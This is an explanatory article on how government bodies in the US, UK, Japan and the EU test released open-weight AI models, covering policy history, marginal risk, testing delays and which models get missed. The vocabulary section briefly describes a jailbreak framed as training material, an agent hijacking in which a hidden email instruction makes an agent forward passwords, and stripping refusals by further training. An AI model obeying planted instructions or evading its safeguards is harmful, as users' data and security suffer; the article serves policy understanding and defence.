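# Government testing and monitoring of released open-weight models

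## Open-weight models and the public bodies that test them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with enough computing power can download the weights, run the model and change it. Since 2024, public bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom and several other countries have downloaded such models, tested them for abilities that affect public safety, such as breaking into computer networks, and published some of the results. Knowing early what these models can do gives defenders time to prepare, but does not enable governments to withdraw them.

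### What publishing the weights changes

A large language model is a long list of numbers and a short program that multiplies and adds them. Llama 3.1 405B, which the US company Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of these numbers. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive, although running the model at a useful speed takes a server with several data-centre chips. Nobody, including Meta, can tell what the model can do by reading these numbers, so someone has to run it and observe what it does.

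"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source". A developer who publishes a model's weights often keeps the training data and code private, and the licence may forbid some uses. But the licence is only a legal restriction, and the developer cannot see whether someone running the model on a private server complies with it.

The weights of a closed-weight model stay on machines that the developer controls, and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface. The developer therefore keeps a good deal of power after release. Because every request passes through its service, it can watch for misuse and ban the users it catches. Anthropic, which develops the closed-weight model Claude, published a 154-page report on people who had used Claude for state-sponsored surveillance and propaganda. Japan Today's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* includes some of these cases. If someone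 finds a way around a safeguard, the developer can repair it for everyone at once, and if the model turns out to be worse than expected, the developer can switch it off.

Publishing a model's weights permanently ends the developer's control over it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, describes what is lost in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its 2026 comparison of open and closed models. Users can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. The developer can publish a better-protected version later, but nobody has to install it, and people who prefer the weaker safeguards will keep the old file. Taking down the download page does not remove the copies already made.

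Hosting companies keep some control over open-weight models after release. Many people use the models through these companies, which can filter requests and close accounts much as a closed-weight developer does. UK AISI says only that such measures "cannot be universally applied" once the weights are public. Someone set on misuse can avoid the hosts that apply them.

Openness also has real benefits, which UK AISI lists before the risks. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to the provider, so a hospital that may not share patient records with an outside company can still use AI on them. The organisation can adapt the model to a particular task, and it pays only for computing. It can also keep using the same version, whereas providers of closed-weight models change and retire them on their own schedule. Those changes are inconvenient for a business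 that has built on a model and a bigger problem for a scientist who wants to repeat an earlier experiment. Some safety research requires access to the weights, including some of the work of UK AISI's Model Transparency team, and open release lets outsiders build on one another's results.

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can no longer change or withdraw that copy, which gives users a stable version but also makes the risk irreversible. Nearly every open-weight model brings the benefits to some degree, whereas UK AISI associates the persistent risk of misuse with models that have dangerous capabilities. Whether a release is worrying therefore depends largely on what the model can do, which a public body can try to measure.

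### The testing bodies

The US body began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI was to be industry's main point of contact in government, make voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluate "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to assess US adversaries' AI systems, look for backdoors in them, and guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The administration's AI Action Plan then directed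 CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Because China's best-known developers publish their weights, this directive made testing open-weight models after release a regular part of CAISI's job.

The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, after the Trump administration adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The task list on its NIST page is almost identical to the 2025 version, with "SI" in place of "AI". Its published assessments of open-weight models carry the older name, CAISI.

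The US centre for AI safety is in an insecure position. It had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that this will soften findings that industry dislikes; others think it could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre had also stopped publishing its assessments, and in August Congress began asking why. The halt in publication is more serious for anyone who relies on the centre's work, and the evidence for it does not rest on anonymous sources alone. The centre continues other work, and on November 24 it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards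 Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the help a model gives a user beyond what that person could already do. A bill to put the centre into law passed a committee stage in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

UK AISI has had an easier time. The British government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the institute's work would not change.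 He also promised, in a statement to UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that it would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The institute still had its 2025 name on November 30, 2026, when its directors published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

Japan and Singapore set up AI safety institutes in 2024. Together with the UK, they led a joint exercise on whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages, which the Australian government describes in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The EU AI Office, which belongs to the European Commission, also took part. Unlike the institutes, it is a regulator as well as a tester, because it helps enforce the EU's AI Act.

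These bodies meet in a network founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, home to DeepSeek and several other leading open-weight developers, was not among them. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). In 2026 it completed its first joint guidance for evaluators, which UK AISI summarises in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

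### When testing happens, and what is under test

Testing before release can still change the product, because a developer can fix the fault or hold the model back if testers find something alarming. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing both before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Access to unreleased models depends on the goodwill of governments as well as developers. In September 2026 the White House asked leading US companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. UK AISI regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

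Testers can evaluate an open-weight model after release without anyone's cooperation, because they download the same file as everyone else. But their results come too late to change that file, whereas the developer of a closed-weight model can fix a weakness found after release. The people who can use a finding about an open-weight model are network defenders, organisations deciding whether to adopt the model, and perhaps the developer when it trains the next version.

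Continuous monitoring is harder for open-weight models than for closed-weight ones. For a closed-weight model, it means checking traffic every day for signs of misuse, which nobody can do for copies on private machines. A government can instead track what open-weight models can do by repeating the same tests on each new leading model, and look for indirect signs of use, such as download counts, but these methods don't show what people are doing with the models. UK AISI has committed to the repeated tests, announcing in its 2026 comparison that it would test Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the same basis as earlier models once the weights were released.

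Test results also depend on which product the testers used. The name DeepSeek can refer to the company, to its models, whose weights anyone can download, or to the chat app and paid interface that the company runs on its own servers. Where a conversation is stored and who can read it depend on the service, so findings about DeepSeek's data storage and access don't apply to a copy that a university runs on its own computers. A refusal may also come from a filter in the app that downloaded copies don't have. UK AISI compared costs using the developers' advertised prices, but it had not run the open-weight models through the developers' own services, and it warned that real costs might differ. The Singapore institute has written separate guidance on testing whole systems rather than models, which UK AISI includes in its account of the network's work.

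### The vocabulary of evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which allows different models' scores to be compared. DualChem, a recent example, is a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed in partnership with the US centre. Models train on huge amounts of text from the internet, where published benchmarks also end up, so a model may score well by memorising answers without having the ability being tested. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026) that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, and that governments therefore need tests of their own. The makers of a held-out benchmark keep it private for this reason, so outsiders cannot check the questions.

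A model on its own only produces output such as text. Asked to plan a train journey, it can describe a plausible route, but it cannot check today's timetable. A scaffold is the software that lets it do so. It passes the model's search to the railway's website, returns the answer, keeps a record of the steps so far and lets the model try again if the first train is full. The same weights can appear much more capable with a good scaffold than with a poor one.

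Elicitation is the effort an evaluator puts into getting the best performance out of a model. A model, like a student, usually does better with a clearly worded question, a calculator and a second attempt. A low score can therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try very hard. UK AISI acknowledged that its 2026 cyber tests probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it had made no special elicitation effort. With open-weight models the problem continues after the test, since users can keep improving the scaffold, or the model itself, for years.

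A model-level safeguard is built into the model through training, such as teaching it to refuse to write an email that pretends to come from a bank. Every copy of the weights includes this safeguard, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further until it complies. UK AISI describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for this reason. A system-level safeguard operates outside the model and works only where someone controls access to it. For example, a provider might use a filter to block the email even if the model would write it, and might close the account of a customer who keeps asking.

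A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. For example, someone who wants a fake bank email might ask for it as sample material for a staff training course. In agent hijacking, the user is the victim. Someone might ask an AI agent to sort their email, and one of the messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's passwords. Both attacks also work on closed-weight models, but the developer of a closed-weight model can respond to a new jailbreak within days. Copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded stay vulnerable, and a determined user may not need a jailbreak, because further training can remove the model's refusals.

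## The case for tracking capabilities across open models

The obvious time for a government to restrict an open-weight model is before release, because nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded. In 2024, however, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the US Department of Commerce that advises the president on telecoms and internet policy, advised against such restrictions for the time being. President Biden had ordered a report on models with widely available weights in October 2023, and NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) after receiving 332 public comments. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor what open-weight models could do and be ready to step in if the risks grew.

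### What NTIA proposed

NTIA weighed three courses in its chapter *Policy Approaches*. Restricting the release of weights might keep a model trained on biological data away from someone planning an attack. But it would slow research, including safety research, and might drive developers abroad, and some commenters thought the US Constitution protected the publication of weights as speech. If developers in other countries went on publishing, the risk would remain. Leaving developers alone, or subsidising open release, would burden them least but leave officials poorly equipped to spot risks early. NTIA chose the middle course, continuous evaluation, and acknowledged its drawbacks. Monitoring would cost money in many agencies and impose duties on companies, and a government that did it badly could spend a great deal without reducing the risk much.

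NTIA's *Recommendations* divide the work into collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it. To collect evidence, officials would standardise audits of AI models and compel them where the law allowed. They would also do their own research and fund research outside government. Much of the testing would be on closed-weight models, because new abilities usually appear in them first. NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which open-weight models to test before release, and wanted the results made public as far as possible.

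Officials would keep a list of specific risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, they would choose one or more capability indicators or other warning signs, a threshold for each, and a set of possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as how well AI agents can act on systems outside themselves, or social, such as how many people use a system. NTIA cared most about leading indicators, which change before open-weight models acquire a dangerous ability. An indicator that changes only afterwards does little to help prevent the release.

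In the evaluation step, officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds. They would also measure the capability lag, the time between a leading closed-weight model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". If a threshold was crossed and the added risk substantially outweighed the added benefit, the government could forbid a class of models, allow the public to use them only through hosted services, or make download sites remove them. It could also leave the models alone and instead control the physical materials for a weapon, or improve the filters that catch fraudulent email. NTIA expected that in many cases the most effective measures would be those that leave the models alone.

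NTIA's *Appendix* works through one risk, that AI models increase the number of people able to make a weapon. It has two indicators. One is the expertise a person would still need with the model's help, from a specialised doctorate down to that of an average adult. The other is how hard the materials are to get, from a heavily regulated supplier down to a local shop. Together they form a grid of sixteen combinations, each with suggested responses:

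- If the weapon takes a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the government does nothing.
- If a specialised master's degree is enough and a specialist supplier sells the materials without legal restriction, the government considers restricting either the models or the materials.
- If an average person could make the weapon but the materials are still heavily regulated, the only response listed is to restrict the models, presumably because the materials are already under control.

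NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and left specialists in each risk to set the actual thresholds. That was sensible, but setting them is the hardest part of the proposal.

The agency admitted that the government lacked the capacity to do this. It asked for social scientists, policy analysts, technical staff with access to the models, and lawyers who knew privacy, free speech, copyright and civil rights law. Agencies would have to share expertise, since experts on pathogens rarely work alongside experts on language models.

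### What became of the proposal

President Trump rescinded Biden's order, which had also called for some developers to report their safety test results to the government. Parts of NTIA's programme continued under other names. CAISI tests individual models and, according to the technology news site The Decoder, has also tracked the cyber capabilities of US and Chinese models since early 2025 on a scale like the one used to rank chess players. This is close to the comparison NTIA wanted, although it groups models by country rather than by whether their weights are public.

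In August 2026 the White House showed AI companies a framework for voluntary government review of advanced models before release, but it exempted open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The review covers closed-weight American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, according to China's state news agency (Xinhua, 2026, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*). Open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities increased sharply. The White House did not intend to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check exactly which models it covers.

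Public thresholds are also hard to find in the work that followed. NIST's summary of CAISI's 2025 DeepSeek evaluation reports that the company's models lagged behind American ones, but it doesn't give a level of performance at which policy would change.

### Marginal risk

NTIA's conclusion that the evidence was insufficient depended on its focus on marginal risk, the risk that publishing weights adds to what people could already do. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from private weights, from other technology such as search engines, and from weights already in circulation.

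*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) had turned the idea into a procedure a few months earlier. An analyst names the threat and who is behind it, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open-weight models, and then assesses how much risk the models add. Finally, the analyst considers how easily defenders could respond and writes down the assumptions.

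One example is the automated search for vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let an attacker break in. The threat comes from lone hackers, small groups and states, who already had tools for this in 2024, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Attackers also have a built-in advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Defenders can respond by running the same tools first, paying outsiders to report flaws, and building systems in layers so that one break-in does not expose everything.

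Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for software flaws with open-weight models. Closed-weight models were not clearly safer, because security engineers routinely look for flaws too, and a provider cannot easily tell them from attackers. Language models were also helping defenders by making fuzzers more thorough. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

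Parts of that judgement are now out of date, and the procedure makes them easy to identify. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone told it to and gave it a way in, according to The Decoder. An analyst would now have to rewrite the entry for what open-weight models add. The entry for defence would also need updating, because around the same time the model-sharing company Hugging Face used open-weight models while defending against an attempted intrusion by OpenAI's models. Neither event shows whether attackers or defenders have gained more.

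The method doesn't always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to sexual images made without the subject's consent and found considerable marginal risk. People could already fake such images with Photoshop, but someone can train an open image model further on pictures of a particular person and share the result with people who have no skill. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, and the researchers saw no feasible way to stop them spreading.

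Measuring a new model's marginal risk against models already public can miss danger that builds up over many releases. Suppose ten developers each publish a model slightly more capable than the last. Each release adds little risk compared with the one before it, yet the tenth model may be far more dangerous than anything available at the start. Comparing a new model with those already public makes sense for a decision about that one release, since withholding something everyone already has achieves nothing. But a government that wants to know how much danger has built up also needs a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do before the first of the ten releases.

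Developers face the same choice of baseline. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other open- and closed-weight models. The trained model did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed-weight model. But OpenAI could monitor how people used o3, so the comparison with other open-weight models better shows what a malicious user would gain from the release.

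### Why the whole set matters

An attacker can choose among all the published models, so the most capable one determines what attackers can do. If one company stops publishing weights while a rival's equally good model stays online, the risk hardly changes. A thorough report on a single model therefore shows only the minimum capability available to attackers.

Which model is most capable also depends on the task. Evo, which works with DNA, RNA and proteins, has about 7 billion parameters (weights), and NTIA noted that some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions. Officials who tracked only the largest chatbots would miss these smaller biological models.

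A model's capabilities can also change after release, and a test of the original file doesn't cover those changes. Users can train the model further on specialised data or merge it with another model, at a small fraction of the cost of training one from scratch. NTIA thought this might help groups that regularly carry out cyberattacks, because they have plenty of their own data to train on. If someone shares the modified model, perhaps without its safeguards, others can use it without repeating the work.

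Price matters because it limits how many attempts an attacker can make. In UK AISI's tests, one long attempt at attacking a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. DeepSeek did not get as far into the network, and repeated attempts won't help if a model lacks a necessary skill. But on shorter tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A new open-weight model can therefore add to the risk without raising the best score, because more people can afford to use existing capabilities, and to use them more often.

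### Preparation time and competition

The British case for tracking concerns network defenders more than lawmakers. UK AISI describes the capability lag as time to prepare, because defenders with access to the best closed-weight models have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. In mid-2026, UK AISI put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, close to the figure in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI.

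This is the same interval that NTIA describes for policymaking, but defenders can make better use of it. A company can fix a lot of software in half a year. Governments are slower. NTIA's own report, which only made recommendations, was published nine months after the president ordered it.

The preparation time helps only those with access to the leading closed-weight models. Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing and Daybreak. In July 2026 the Trump administration began deciding who would get the newest models, and the White House set up a clearinghouse with industry to deal with software vulnerabilities, as CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A small hospital outside these arrangements may have to wait for the open-weight version, which attackers will get on the same day.

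The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 (archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) gives different reasons for testing. A passage on free speech calls for evaluating Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, with CAISI to publish the results "as appropriate". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, read this as clearly aimed at the growing popularity of Chinese models. In a later passage on national security, the administration repeated the task of looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems and told CAISI to assess how widely people have adopted foreign AI and the state of international competition.

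The administration expected the risks in leading American models to show what adversaries would soon possess, much as NTIA's report treated closed-weight models as an early sign of what open-weight models would do. The plan also leaves developers to decide whether to publish their models' weights, and it calls for leading American open models, partly because they could become the world's standard.

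The purpose of testing affects how officials read a result. A defender would take a DeepSeek model that trails the best American one as a sign that there is some time to prepare. Commerce Secretary Lutnick took CAISI's 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST. The measurements may be equally sound for both purposes, but a programme that selects models by nationality can overlook an American open-weight model that is just as useful to a criminal. CAISI did include gpt-oss in the DeepSeek evaluation, as one of the American models for comparison.

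### Objections

NTIA itself raised the most serious objection: most research is on models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify holding a model back may arrive only after its release. Testing closed-weight models first and testing quickly both partly address this. Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to users on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, giving defenders up to four days' warning. They had that time because Moonshot launched its service before publishing the weights, and they would have none if a developer published the weights on the first day.

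Officials may also track the wrong indicator. Biden's order defined the models of concern partly by size, as those with at least tens of billions of parameters. Within months Meta released Llama 3 8B, which had too few parameters, at 8 billion, to meet that definition but beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks. NTIA cited this example in arguing against relying on size alone. It proposed ten factors, including training data, the range of tasks a model can do, the number of people using it and its measured performance. Several indicators are more reliable than one, but they can disagree, and then someone has to decide which to trust. Continually revising the indicators, which NTIA also recommended, is probably a better safeguard, but it requires permanent staff.

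People who favour restrictions also complain that monitoring gives officials a respectable reason to wait. Thresholds address this, because a government that has decided in advance what it will do at a given level of danger has less to argue about when that level is reached. But NTIA's version is only a loose commitment, since the responsible agency "may or may not decide to recommend" the responses in the grid. Without published thresholds, the commitment is even looser, and the complaint then seems to me largely justified.

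Supporters of open release may instead fear that monitoring is the first stage of a ban. NTIA gave them some grounds for this by saying openly that its approach preserved the option to restrict future models. Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that officials had discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models, in order to discourage the practice. Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that there was still no general ban in October 2026, but that Washington was already using narrower measures such as limits on government purchasing.

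Governments can restrict models without measuring their capabilities, however, and would then have to rely on cruder criteria. The disclosure plan would apply to a Chinese model because of its origin, regardless of what it could do. Test results can also count against a restriction. In 2024, NTIA advised against one because there was not enough evidence of marginal risk.

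## Which released models are tested, and how soon

A public body can test published weights without the developer's permission, but it needs an agreement or a legal power to test a closed-weight model before release. US agencies usually rely on agreements. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 lets the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", but developers submit them for review voluntarily, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Testers don't have time to test every open-weight model, so they have to choose which ones to test.

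### How the testers choose

For its 2026 comparison, UK AISI selected models that were candidates, when they came out, to lead open-weight models in cyber capability. It selected two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The testers have to choose before they know the results, so they presumably rely on early users' reports and the developer's own scores. Those scores can overstate a model's capability. DeepSeek's figures put V4-Pro level with American models about two months old, whereas CAISI (2026) found that it performed like one about eight months old. An inflated score does little harm at this stage, because at worst the testers evaluate a model that didn't need it. They are more likely to miss a capable model if its developer publishes no impressive scores.

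CAISI's summaries state no explicit rule for choosing models, but in practice CAISI tests each new leading Chinese model. It described Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model at its release, and V4 Pro as the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated so far. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model from any country when it came out.

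Japan's AI Safety Institute tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, because it did not want to assume that the result it had reported for GLM-5.2 still held, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (日本時事新聞, 2026). New versions were arriving quickly, and others had reported that GLM-5.3 was better than GLM-5.2 at writing attack code.

Testing only the model likely to be most capable makes sense if attackers will use the best model available, but they can also use two models together. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, ran V4 Pro and an earlier Z.ai model, GLM 5.1, on ten scenarios in which the model had to find and exploit a weakness. V4 Pro was weaker, so a tester looking only for a new leader would have skipped it. But because it approached the problems differently, adding it to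 GLM 5.1 increased what open-weight models could do.

### How long the reports take

The table gives the dates of public assessments that concentrate on particular open-weight models. The last column counts days from announcement to report.

| Model | Announced | Weights published | Report published | Testing body | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | January to August 2025 | January to August 2025 | September 30, 2025 | CAISI | about 40 for V3.1, about 250 for R1 |
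| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | CAISI | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | by April 28, 2026 | by the end of April 2026 | May 1, 2026 | CAISI | at least 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | June 16, 2026 | July 17, 2026 | CAISI | 31 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | June 16, 2026 | October 2, 2026 | Japan's institute | 108 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | due by July 27, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | 7 |
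| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026 | about August 28, 2026 | September 2026 | CAISI | 18 to 47 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026 | about August 28, 2026 | October 30, 2026 | Japan's institute | 77 |

UK AISI's comparison, which covers GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, came out before the end of July. As of late November 2026, NIST's publication list had no newer report on an open-weight model.

Testing accounts for only part of the delay. CAISI finished its work on GLM-5.2 in 22 days and published nine days later. The private security firms Graphistry and Semgrep were quicker. Both had evaluated the model by June 25, nine days after its release, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Their tests were narrower, covering security investigations and finding vulnerabilities, while CAISI also examined the model's safeguards and general abilities.

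New models arrive so often that a month's delay can leave a test report out of date. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 appeared one day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which proved stronger on the same cyber tests. On October 2, Japan's institute reported, based on GLM-5.2, that the ability to write advanced attack code had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. GLM-5.3 had by then been available to download for about five weeks. Four weeks after its first report, the institute published a second, which found that GLM-5.3 wrote much better attack code than GLM-5.2. The October 2 finding was accurate for the model tested, but a company that relied on it to plan its defences would have been misled.

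Faster testing can also lead to publishing wrong results. When Japan's institute first ran GLM-5.3, the model scored below its predecessor. Staff checked the logs and found that the model had never submitted its work for grading on 32 of 41 tasks. They changed three settings and ran both models again, and GLM-5.3 scored higher. If the institute had published the first result to save time, it would have told defenders that the new model was almost harmless.

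Politics could have lengthened the delays further. After press reports in June 2026 that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials asking them to let it publish as much of its research as possible. CAISI still published findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and on GLM-5.3 in September. Either the reported halt was short or it did not cover Chinese open-weight models. The second seems more likely, because Congress was still asking about missing assessments in August.

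### The window before the weights come out

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service first, which gave testers up to eleven days to test it before the weights were due. During such a period, the developer can still change the model or delay releasing the weights.

However, testing a model through a hosted service is harder than testing it from downloaded weights. The testers ran only some of their cyber evaluations on K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. NIST gives a wider margin of error for K3's overall cyber score than for other models' scores because K3's is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Without the weights, testers also cannot train the model further to see what a determined user might get it to do.

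Z.ai announced on August 14 that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. In the meantime, it gave access only to selected security partners, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported. At least one outside company, Proximal, had already produced software engineering results for the model by the day of the announcement, and these appear on the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*.

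No government published an assessment of GLM-5.3 in the two weeks before its weights were released, although that gap was longer than K3's. CAISI's report came out after the release. Z.ai's restrictions may have made GLM-5.3 harder for a foreign government to access than K3, which Moonshot offered through a public service. CAISI may also have chosen to wait for the weights so that it could test the model thoroughly. When the weights were released and the model could no longer be recalled, the public had only Z.ai's own claims and a few private results.

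US officials could have warned Moonshot and Z.ai, or threatened their business in America, but could not have ordered them to keep the weights private, because both companies are Chinese. By contrast, on June 12 Commerce Secretary Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of two closed-weight models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and the company disabled access to them, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The order worked because Anthropic is subject to American law and runs the models on machines it controls.

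Beijing could have intervened. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported a week before the K3 announcement that some analysts thought it might, because models such as GLM-5.2 were closing in on the best closed-weight ones and Chinese officials had to weigh the security risks against a strategy built on open release. There is no public sign that they intervened in either case. The European Union gained enforcement powers over general-purpose AI on August 2, too late for K3's planned release but twelve days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Two weeks would have been very little time to use them. In practice, the developers made the decision. Z.ai promised to use its delay to look for problems, but no outside body was entitled to judge the results.

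### Which models get missed

All the CAISI reports on NIST's list that focus on an open-weight model cover models from Chinese developers. OpenAI's gpt-oss appears only as a comparison, and no report on the list is dedicated to a model from the French developer Mistral. The most prominent government test of an American open-weight model is still the International Network's early joint exercise on Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI itself produced the fullest public study of dangerous uses of gpt-oss.

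There is a reasonable case for testing mostly Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the US lacks an open-weight model that can compete with Chinese ones on price and performance. If Chinese developers have the strongest open-weight models, a tester who chose the strongest regardless of nationality would still choose mostly Chinese ones.

The defence fails if the aim is to cover the models people use. CAISI found that a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had fewer than 5% as many Hugging Face downloads as gpt-oss had at the same age. A weakness in gpt-oss would probably have affected many more users. The government was already running gpt-oss on its test equipment, so publishing a separate report on it would have taken comparatively little work.

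Small models and derivative models also get little attention. One exception, from outside the government bodies, is a study by the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow of DeepSeek models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. It used COMPL-AI, a set of 27 benchmarks based on the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The DeepSeek versions produced less toxic text than the models they were built on, though the study also found shortcomings under the Act. Public bodies could test a few of the most downloaded derivatives, though they could not test every one.

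Coverage is even narrower outside cybersecurity. The joint report on K3 and both Japanese reports deal only with cyber capabilities, and UK AISI warned readers not to draw conclusions about other abilities from its comparison. CAISI's testing of GLM-5.2 was broader and measured how often the model refused sensitive biological questions. For K3, much less information is available on whether it could help with biological weapons than on its hacking abilities.

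Governments do not publish some of their test results. UK AISI tested open-weight models released between January and September 2025 but did not publish the results at the time. In 2026 it gave only an overall range for how far they had trailed closed-weight models, so outsiders cannot see how any one model performed. The US order of June 2 goes further by setting up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. According to Budd's letter, the head of the NSA decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. There is a case for keeping a report secret when attackers could use it to choose a model for a particular job. Defenders need an overall score, which reveals much less.

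### The EU's power to evaluate

The EU AI Office is the only testing body with a legal right to examine a model even if its developer objects. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the office evaluate a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, if the developer has provided too little information in response to a request, or if the office's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, has issued a formal alert about systemic risks. The office can then appoint experts from the panel and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A developer who refuses faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

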